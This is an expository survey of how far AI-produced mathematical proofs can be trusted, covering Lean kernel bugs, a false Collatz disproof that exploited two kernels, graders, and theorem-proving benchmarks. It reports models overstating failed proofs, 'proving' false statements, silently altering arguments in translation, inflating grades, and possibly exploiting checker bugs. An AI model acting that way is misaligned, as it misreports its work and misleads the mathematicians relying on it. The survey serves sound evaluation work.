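In December 2025, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) called for challenge files for many open problems. At the time, Rute wasn't sure that anyone used Comparator. In the same discussion, Elliot Glazer imagined a website where anyone could submit a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and receive either congratulations or an explanation of the error. Less than a year later, there was a proof to submit, and members of the community wrote a challenge file for it. Two independent tools, Comparator and a comparison mode in a newer checker,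 con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement.

Sutherland also listed the axioms that the proof depends on and found only Lean's three standard ones. One makes equivalent statements equal, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one concerns building new types by treating related elements as equal. Listing the axioms takes little effort and catches real problems. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss recalled that some of the proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had exploited a bug in an old version of Lean that sometimes let a failed tactic close the goal with `sorry` without a warning. Listing their axioms with `#print axioms` would have exposed these proofs immediately.

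Timothy Chow pointed out in the same discussion that a well-known conjecture is the easier case. For a lemma in a new preprint, experts usually haven't agreed on a formal statement. The average referee would find it very hard to tell whether the Lean theorem matches the one in the text, even if its author were cooperative.

### Does the proof rely on a kernel bug?

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Extensive computer searches have found no exception.

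Kumar's proof was invalid, but it contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it because the kernel was missing a check. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the developers had a fix an hour later. He describes the fault as a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

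The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent Lean kernel written in Rust. It made the check that the official kernel had left out, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both kernels' bugs. The copy of nanoda was a week old, and its developers had already fixed the bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, although he could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

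Unrelated bugs in two independent kernels are very unlikely to let the same invalid proof through by accident. But a person or program may deliberately search for an invalid proof that both kernels accept, so independent kernels give less protection against such a search than against ordinary mistakes.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the problem starts with the kernel's design. He argues that Lean's kernel contains rules that other systems derive from simpler ones. Isabelle, for example, constructs definitions of recursive data structures from a few basic principles. The construction is laborious, but it takes place outside the kernel, so mistakes in it can't cause a contradiction. Lean's kernel includes the code for such definitions, and the bug was in that code. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness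 bugs too. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

De Moura's account, published two days after Paulson's, partly answers this. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. They found several more programming mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. This shows that the two kernels often have different weaknesses, but because the mistakes came from a deliberate search, it doesn't show that nanoda has ever stopped a false proof that someone believed. Paulson's argument for a smaller kernel still seems right, and Lean's developers have since begun to simplify theirs.

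An AI agent given a hard theorem to prove might look for a bug in the proof checker instead. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had asked it to, though he had seen publicity stunts made to look as if an agent had done so unprompted.

### Checkers that come with a proof

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, responded to the bugs by trying to build a checker with a mathematical guarantee. His first version, which he began at the end of July, was meant to justify each of its steps within set theory. This would have guaranteed every proof it accepted, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use.

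Breitner's next checker, con-leche, has a guarantee that covers all proofs in advance. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof that it is consistent, under Breitner's close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that, for any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts, there are sets that behave as the collection requires. No sets can satisfy a contradiction, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

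This guarantee still assumes that the set theory the proof uses is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have let an error through. The proof covers con-leche's algorithm, but the program people run also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which may have their own bugs.

To reduce the last of these risks, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, then used a verification tool to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. If both programs accept a proof, a compiler error is unlikely to be the reason, since the same error would have to occur in both Lean's compiler and Rust's.

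Con-leche is meant to guard against bugs in the official kernel, but it relies on that kernel to be right about only one fixed proof, which other kernels can check too. Without con-leche, people would have to trust the official kernel on every new proof, including proofs designed to exploit its bugs.

The assumption about set theory goes slightly beyond what most mathematicians use. Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent together with the existence of infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinities so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved a stronger result in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, that Lean's logic and this extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. The Riemann hypothesis can be written as such a statement,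 so anyone who accepts the extended set theory has no separate reason to doubt Lean's logic when it is used to prove the hypothesis.

Sutherland ran several kernels on Alpöge's proof on the day of its release:

| Checker | Description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | Lean's official kernel, run again on the compiled files | accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | independent kernel in Rust | accepted the exported proof after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
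| con-leche | kernel in Lean with a proof of consistency | accepted 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | kernel in Lean, with its verification still in progress | accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only with a higher limit on computation |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron bundled with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one type definition in the proof. The con-leche result in the table is from a newer version. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that, by the next day, con-ron and several third-party checkers written in other programming languages had also accepted the proof.

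### The classical and the generalised hypothesis

The joint certification of 21 November covers the classical Riemann hypothesis, one of five theorems in Alpöge's release. The other four include the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. A Dirichlet L-function is the sum for ζ(s) with each term multiplied by a weight that depends on the remainder when we divide n by a fixed number. If we divide by 4, for example, the weight can be +1 for remainder 1, −1 for remainder 3 and 0 for even numbers. The generalised hypothesis is that every zero of such a function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½. If every weight is 1, the function is ζ(s), so the classical hypothesis is a special case.

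Sutherland's machine checks covered all five theorems, and so did separate ones by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who describes them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But only the classical hypothesis uses Mathlib's own formal statement. The release defines the other four propositions in a separate file, as pengowray's map of the code in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows. On 26 November, Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reported that the Lean groups had still certified only the classical hypothesis.

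There is little room for doubt about what the formal statement of the generalised Riemann hypothesis means. The challenge file for all five theorems imports only Mathlib, so a reader doesn't have to work through thousands of lines of new definitions. Rubinstein published the formal statements and explained why they express the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised version. But they cover only Dirichlet L-functions, as Sutherland notes, and mathematicians also use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for claims about other functions.

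Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a second, much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems on 25 November. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran Comparator on this edition with six kernels, including con-leche and con-ron, and all six accepted it within five hours.

### Does a Lean proof vouch for the paper beside it?

Many formal proofs come with a paper in ordinary mathematical language, but Lean checks only the code. In OpenAI's October release, 290 theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves a lesser result, the paper's Corollary 5.4.

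Even if the code proves the main theorem, the proof in the paper can still be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a faulty proof in which they factor p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and assert that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. The rest of the argument also fails, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

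They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean. The model returned code that compiled, but it had silently corrected the argument. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), where (x − 1)² is never negative and x + 1 is nonnegative for x ≥ −1. Someone who saw only that the Lean version compiled might conclude that the original proof was correct.

The model also changed a correct proof. The theorem was that if A is a real symmetric matrix, the diagonal entries of A² have a nonnegative sum. The written proof first changes coordinates so that A is diagonal. The Lean proof skips this step and uses the symmetry of A to write the sum as a sum of squares. Both proofs are correct, but Lean did not check the written one.

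Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026 OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof that solutions can blow up in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. One lemma in the paper concerns the equation Nφ = F, where F is a periodic function of two variables and N takes the derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the derivatives of φ up to order m by those of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

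The extra derivative comes from a different way of making an infinite sum converge. The sum runs over all pairs of whole numbers, and the paper uses the fact that it converges if the terms shrink like the inverse cube of the distance from the origin. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative of F and gives a weaker bound. The weaker bound is enough for the main theorem, which Lean accepted, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's sharper bound elsewhere has only the written proof to rely on.

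In another case, an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, the Lean version differs from the paper in both its bound and its argument. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between two solutions. The bound in Lean also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and Bastounis and colleagues could not recover the paper's bound from it. They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. When they pointed GPT-6 Astra to the two passages and asked about mistranslations, it reported both discrepancies after about three minutes each, so models can help find such differences as well as introduce them.

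Their explanation for the differences is convincing. A model that translates a written proof into Lean typically revises its code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem. This process doesn't test whether the code follows the written argument. If the argument has a gap, the model must find another way to prove the theorem before Lean will accept the code.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that any translator would have limits. They imagine a textbook that lists all polynomials with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ. The textbook's author picks one, p, and defines N as the least natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. A faithful translator must translate the passage if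 N exists and refuse if it doesn't.

Lean's acceptance does not show which case applies. Suppose p is x₁ + x₂ − n. Every n then has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so N does not exist. But Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gets N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity even though the passage never defined a number.

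If k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every p whether N exists. The proof uses the theorem that settled Hilbert's tenth problem, which shows that polynomial equations can represent computer programs. For every program there is a polynomial p such that p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. So N exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Even a device that could determine whether a program halts on any given input could not always determine whether N exists. It could find an input on which the program runs forever, if there is one, but no finite number of tests would establish that there is none. More complicated definitions lead to even harder problems, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

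From this, Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". Their theorem rules out a translator that gives the right answer for every text, but human translators can't do that either. A translator could require a Lean proof that N exists before using it, and give up if it found none. It would fail to translate some meaningful passages but would never make this mistake. Undecidability also has little to do with the differences they found in OpenAI's code, since it is easy to see that m + 4 and m + 5 are different.

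They recommend that a written proof get the same peer review whether or not it comes with Lean code. Otherwise, mathematicians might accept a wrong explanation because the theorem it explains is true, and then try to use its ideas on other problems. This advice doesn't depend on the undecidability argument.

If the formal statement is right and the kernels accept the proof, the theorem is proved, even if every argument in the accompanying paper is wrong. The Riemann hypothesis was proved in this sense before anyone had a complete account for human readers. Rubinstein has been writing one with the help of several models. His 265-page draft of 22 November derives the hypothesis from thirteen numbered assumptions, none of which it proves outright.

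## How far can a model's proof in ordinary mathematical language be trusted?

Rubinstein wrote his draft for human readers, in a form that no kernel can check. Language models also write informal proofs, usually much more easily than they write Lean proofs. The best evidence of how often these informal proofs are correct comes from experts' grades, which have risen sharply since early 2025.

### The 2025 US Olympiad

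By early 2025, the leading models did about as well as top students on competitions that ask only for a number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could also write proofs. The researchers gave eleven models four attempts at each of the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Testing began within hours of the problems' release, before solutions could enter any training data. Two experts graded every solution out of 7, for a maximum of 42 across the six problems, and most of the models were graded anonymously.

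The best model, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3. Seven of the models averaged 2 points or less, and only one of their 168 solutions received full marks.

Problem 5 shows why a model that was good at finding answers could do so badly. It asks for all positive integers k such that

(C(n, 0)ᵏ + C(n, 1)ᵏ + … + C(n, n)ᵏ) / (n + 1)

is an integer for every positive integer n. When n is 2, the expression is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1)/3, which is an integer only if k is even. Trying a few more values of n suggests that every even k works, and this is the right answer. A competition that marks only answers would give full credit for it. The Olympiad also wants a reason why even k works for every n, which is most of the difficulty, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7. On problems like this, models often checked small cases and asserted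 that the pattern continued.

The most common errors were in logic, including steps labeled "trivial" when the whole proof depended on them. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models' answers were almost always presented as successful. The exceptions were two attempts by OpenAI's o3 on problem 2, which included a statement that it had no rigorous solution.

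### Olympiad results since then

Four months later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, gives both scores as 35 out of 42. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its own.

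In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced that their AI had scored full marks at that year's IMO, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading and that the rules forbade human help. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored full marks.

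The USAMO scores rose just as fast. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the evaluation platform MathArena, gives GPT-5.5 a score of 98% on the 2026 problems. A panel of models proposed the grades, and people then reviewed every solution. On the 2025 Putnam competition, an open DeepSeek model scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human participants. The official jury graded its proofs, knowing that a model had written them.

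### Research problems

Olympiad problems are hard, but they have short solutions that use only school mathematics. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests models on research problems whose solutions are known but not yet published. Its first batch, in February 2026, was informal, and participants ran their own systems. OpenAI says in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment. Results selected this way can't show how often a single attempt is right.

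For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that 30 experts refereed 39 solutions to ten problems, much as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had produced which. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was so confident a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to check the correction. Seventeen solutions passed, three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected 19. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, used on its own, passed on five of the ten problems.

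The third batch followed in October 2026, with ten new problems. First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores to discourage systems from submitting wrong proofs. Each solution received a correctness score between −1 and 1, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, a 2026 paper on another such system, explains that 0.5 or more counted as correct and that a missing solution scored zero. These were the results:

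| System | Main models used | Submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 |

ProofCouncil is a program that calls several models many times and has them check the work. It cost $1,888 to run on the ten problems, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. Building a program around a model doesn't always improve results, though. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra and solved fewer problems than the model did alone.

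If a wrong proof loses as many points as a correct one earns, a system should submit only proofs that are more likely right than wrong. Siege submitted no proof for five problems, and two of the five proofs it submitted still weren't correct. With so few problems, all of these rates are very uncertain. For example, seven correct solutions out of ten are compatible with a long-run success rate from about 35% to 93%.

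### What goes wrong

The June referee reports describe the errors in detail. One problem, from the geometer Larry Guth, was to prove an inequality about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the problem itself, attributed it to an earlier paper of Guth's that contains no such theorem, and deduced the result from it. Momus, a system from Princeton, used two inequalities that can't be true for boxes of every size, because making both boxes c times as large multiplies one side by c⁴ and the other by c⁵.

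Other errors were harder to see. In a problem about a random process, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had to show that the process has at most one stable long-run distribution. It cited a real result but misstated it as holding everywhere. The result holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions of probability zero, and ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

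Many solutions explained routine steps at length and then hurried over the hardest one, sometimes with a reference to "standard arguments". This makes them tiring to referee, because most of the text is correct and the amount of detail doesn't indicate where the gap is. References had improved by October, but First Proof still judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. Errors also get into released work. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that within days of OpenAI's October release, the company had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs.

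### Proofs of false statements

In two of the June problems, Momus tried to prove something false. BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark that shares authors with *Proof or Bluff?*, tests for this directly by asking models to prove competition theorems altered to make them false. GPT-5, the best model in that study, went along with the false statement 29% of the time.

BrokenArXiv, one of MathArena's benchmarks, takes results from the abstracts of recent research papers and changes each one so that it must be false if the paper is right, for example by reversing an implication. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it can't prove it. Another model marks the answers, which is fairly safe here because it only has to recognise whether an answer claims to be a proof.

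| Model | USAMO 2026 score | False research statements it did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 solved nearly every Olympiad problem, yet it claimed to prove more than 60% of the false statements. Every statement on an Olympiad paper is true, so a model can score well without considering whether a statement is false. A researcher doesn't know whether a new conjecture is true, and asking a model to "prove" it suggests that it is. Asking the model to prove or disprove the conjecture at least removes that hint. These models are from spring 2026, and the improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 suggests that the weakness can shrink quickly.

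Some evaluations now guard against both false premises and invented theorems. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, adapts BrokenMath's prompts for its provers and graders. It also checks the statements a proof cites against their original sources before scoring the proof.

### Training a grader, and checking it

In reinforcement learning on informal proofs, no kernel can supply the reward, so developers train a learned grader to do it. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, shows how this works:

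1. Experts score a collection of proofs as 0, ½ or 1. A model learns to write a critique of each proof and to predict the expert's score.
2. A model could predict the right score and still invent the faults in its critique. A second model therefore checks whether the faults are real and whether they justify the score. Its verdict becomes part of the grader's reward.
3. The prover learns to write proofs that the grader scores highly. It also has to assess its own proof, and it earns more by admitting a flaw than by falsely claiming success.
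4. As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to find. The developers then run the grader many times on each new proof, and use the combined verdicts as training data for a better grader.

The second model makes it easier to catch the grader's unfounded judgments, but it is also learned and can make mistakes. The system ultimately depends on the proofs and critiques that human experts scored. It has no counterpart to the theorem about con-leche, which covers every proof the checker will ever accept.

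Another way to get training data is to add errors to correct proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a model insert errors worth a chosen number of points, then criticise and revise the proof until the errors matched the target grade. Two experts checked 50 of these proofs, and the target grade was within one point of the experts' grade for about 83% of them. Training on such proofs brought graders' marks closer to those of human experts.

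### How well do graders agree with experts?

Early models were very unreliable graders of proofs. Petrov and colleagues had three models grade proofs using the marking scheme and a correct solution for each problem. o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while experts gave them 0.9. Another grader, o4-mini, came closer to the experts' scores but gave OpenAI's models noticeably inflated scores.

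A year later, *Beyond Benchmarks* found that human review hardly changed the panel's grades for the 2026 USAMO. Individual graders still varied. Claude Opus 4.6's proofs scored 47.0% after review, and GPT-5.4 also gave them 47.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%. Because the human reviewers started from existing grades, they may have agreed with the panel more than they would have if they had graded from scratch.

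Ospanov and colleagues got a less favorable result for model graders, using 48 solutions in which people had deliberately hidden errors. Two experts who graded the solutions independently gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on quadratic weighted kappa, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count much more than small ones. None of the 20 models agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. Hidden errors in otherwise correct proofs are probably a better test of a grader than ordinary failed attempts, many of which are obviously wrong.

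Favouritism seems to be a smaller problem than leniency. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, found that graders favoured models from their own family only slightly, if at all, which is far too little to explain their grade inflation. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap graders agreed with the reference verdicts on pass or fail as well as the leading models did, at 1% to 10% of the cost.

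### What a grader's approval is worth

Suppose that 10% of candidate proofs are correct and that a grader is right 95% of the time, on correct and incorrect proofs alike. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 95 of the 100 correct proofs and 45 of the 900 incorrect ones, so an accepted proof has about a 68% chance of being correct (95/140). If half of the candidates were correct, that chance would be 95%. The same grader's acceptances are therefore much less reliable on hard problems, where fewer candidates are correct, than on easy ones.

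Making many attempts at each problem can lower the figure further. The average of 10% might come from a prover that gets half its attempts right on a fifth of the problems and never succeeds on the rest. Let it make 64 attempts at every problem and hand in one that the grader accepts. On the problems it can solve, it will almost certainly have an accepted proof, which is correct with probability 0.95. On each of the others, if the grader's mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one of the 64 wrong proofs gets through is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 0.96. The probability that an accepted proof is correct is now

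(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.96) ≈ 0.20.

The prover solves twice as many problems as it did with one attempt, but its user receives about four wrong proofs for every correct one. A sound kernel would have rejected the wrong proofs and left those problems unsolved, so the extra attempts would have done no harm.

Picking the proof with the highest score can favour wrong proofs that the grader overrates. If a grader badly overrates one wrong proof in a thousand, a prover that writes a thousand proofs will probably produce one of these, and it may outscore a correct proof. Training the prover to raise its score also pushes it towards errors the grader misses.

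Some developers respond by grading each proof many times. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training Nvidia's Nemotron models, describes a search in which a model writes 128 proofs of a problem and checks each one 64 times. The search accepts a proof only if at least 60 of its checks are usable and every usable check gives it full marks. If no proof passes, the model revises the best 32 and tries again, for up to eight rounds.

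If the checks were independent and each was right 95% of the time, this rule would reject about 95% of the correct proofs, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. It can work only if the model gives a good proof the same verdict nearly every time. But then a flaw that the model doesn't recognise may also get past all 64 checks. In tests of cheap graders, requiring unanimity did make accepted proofs more reliable, while a majority vote accepted more of the correct ones. A different model or a person is a better safeguard against such flaws than another check by the same model. The Nemotron study accordingly had a separate panel of models score the final proofs.

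### Why not write everything in Lean?

Much current research uses concepts that Mathlib doesn't define yet. MathArena asked models for Lean proofs of 41 statements from recent papers, and GPT-5.5, which scored 98% on the USAMO, proved 17% of them. A model writing in ordinary language can start from any definitions its readers already know.

People can also learn from an informal proof. In June, ProofCouncil solved the problem about the random process using a different method from the human authors' and obtained a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, and a specialist could now use the method elsewhere. Many correct proofs are much less pleasant to read. In October, a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compared correct proofs by different models and found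 large differences in style. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs, and GPT-5.6 Sol adapted best to a requested technique.

Models have also become useful for checking human proofs. On 20 November 2026, the day Alpöge released his Lean proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months studying the draft. Vakil updated his post roughly eight hours later to say that several readers, using different AI models, had reported problems with the proof (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

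A model's report of an error needs checking too, because models sometimes object to valid steps. When *To Err Is Human* (2025) used GPT-5 to look for wrong formulas and calculations in published AI papers, human experts checked 316 of the alleged mistakes. But checking an alleged mistake usually means reading one passage, and an explicit counterexample can show in minutes that a lemma is false. A model's report that it found nothing wrong in 940 pages is much weaker evidence, since nobody can confirm it without reading them all.

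## What do theorem-proving benchmarks measure?

Grading an informal proof takes an expert, or a model used in place of one. Formal benchmarks use a proof checker instead. Each benchmark is a list of formal statements without proofs, and a prover's score is the share of statements for which it produces a proof that the checker accepts.

A solved item shows that one formal statement has a proof, regardless of how the prover found it or how many attempts failed first. A score alone is not enough evidence for the broader conclusions people usually want to draw, such as that the prover is reliable or that it would do as well on other mathematics.

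### The main benchmarks

miniF2F is an early benchmark that researchers still use widely. It has 244 problems for testing provers and another 244 for developing them. According to *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025), which translates it into another language, 80 of the test problems come from competitions for school students, including 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the rest from mathematics courses. The first scores were tiny. *MiniF2F* (2021) reports that GPT-f, working in Metamath, proved 1.3% of the test problems with one attempt each and 1.6% with eight. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists 30.7% for a program built on GPT-4 Turbo in February 2024 and 88.9% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025.

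ProofNet contains 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks. Kim and Yun's models proved about 19% of them. The highest score on Wizwand's *theorem proving* page, which collects published results, is 47.3%, but it dates from spring 2026, so it is weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do.

*PutnamBench* (2024) introduced 640 theorems from the Putnam competition, in which the median contestant typically scores zero out of 120. The Lean version has since grown to 672. When George Tsoukalas announced the benchmark on the Lean community's forum in July 2024, the methods he and his colleagues had tried in Lean had solved one problem in total.

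*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 graduate-level mathematics problems from qualifying exams and advanced textbooks. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, proved 33.5% of them. Vals AI now runs a revised version, *ProofBench* (2026), with half of the problems public and half private.

Several newer sets consist of research mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* has 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures and 2,923 solved research problems. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) presents AnnalsChallenge, which contains the main results of 50 recent papers from that journal. *Live Lean Triathlon* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues) collects 110 theorems, most from Wikipedia, and tests agents on 20.

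For PutnamBench, the latest record comes from Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026). The table gives the best or latest result for each set.

| Benchmark | Problems | Result | Date | Attempts and budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, test half | 244 | 243 solved (Seed-Prover) | July 2025 | developers' "medium" search setting | *From Solvers to Research* |
| ProofNet | 371 | 47.3% (LongCat-Flash-Prover) | spring 2026 | 32 attempts | Wizwand |
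| PutnamBench | 672 | all solved (Aleph Prover) | August 2026 | repeated runs, averaging $74 per problem | Logical Intelligence |
| ProofBench, private half | 100 | all solved (three Claude models and Aleph Prover) | October 2026 | Claude: one run of up to 40 turns; Aleph Prover: up to $500 per problem | Vals AI |
| Formal Conjectures, frozen set of non-open statements | 100 | 68 solved (Claude Opus 5 with Lean) | 2026 | one run; agents cost up to $100 per problem | *Formal Conjectures* |
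| AnnalsChallenge | 50 | 40 solved (Axiom Prover) | October 2026 | no common limit | Browning and colleagues |
| Live Lean Triathlon, tested subset | 20 | more than 14 solved (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 2026 | average cost below $30 per problem | Cao and colleagues |

### Attempts and budgets

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 88.9% of the benchmark problems when allowed 8,192 attempts at each. With that many attempts, a prover has a 91% chance of solving a problem even if each attempt has only a 0.03% chance of success, so the score doesn't show how often a single attempt would succeed.

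A participant on the Lean community's forum pointed out in January 2026 that the number of attempts is no longer well defined for agents, because an agent can call Lean many times before it submits anything. In its August run on PutnamBench, Aleph Prover called Lean an average of 2,538 times per successful proof, and 37,061 times for one proof.

That run also shows how much a perfect score can depend on money. Logical Intelligence started with a limit of $100 per problem, relaunched the unsolved problems with $300 and then $1,000, and gave the last few another $500. The run cost about $49,700 in total, including $1,469 for the most expensive problem. Moalla and colleagues' simple agent solved 598 of the same 672 problems (89%) at about $1.08 per problem. The perfect score therefore cost almost seventy times as much per problem, though the systems were different.

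On ProofBench, one algebraic geometry problem made the difference between scores of 99 and 100. Aleph Prover failed to prove it with a $75 limit, and failed again each of the three times Vals AI repeated the attempt. With a $500 limit, it succeeded at a cost of $113. Vals AI ran every other entrant only once.

Time varies just as much. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) compares three systems that each solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. They took 789, 2,577 and 3,889 minutes, while human contestants get six hours (360 minutes). Axiom Math built the system that took 2,577 minutes, and its *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the system had solved eight problems by the end of the competition and solved the other four over the following days.

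Giving every model the same turn limit makes a comparison fairer, but it also affects what the score measures. ProofBench gives a model 40 turns and grades only what it submits. DeepSeek V4 proved nearly everything it submitted but scored only 16%, because it usually ran out of turns before submitting. Vals AI warns that differences near the bottom of its table mostly reflect how often models fail to submit in time, not their ability in formal mathematics.

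### Problems the prover may have seen

Solutions to Olympiad and Putnam problems are easy to find online, so most language models have probably read many of them in training. *PutnamBench* argued that direct contamination was impossible because nobody had written formal proofs of its problems. This was reasonable in 2024, but a model that remembers a published informal solution already has the main idea and only has to translate it into a formal proof. The argument also weakens as developers publish the formal proofs their provers find.

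A system can also look things up during the test. Vals AI couldn't switch off web search in Harmonic's Aristotle, which searched the web on 60 of the 100 ProofBench problems. Aristotle solved all 40 problems on which it didn't search and 46 of the other 60. It may have searched when a problem was hard, so these numbers don't show how much the searches helped.

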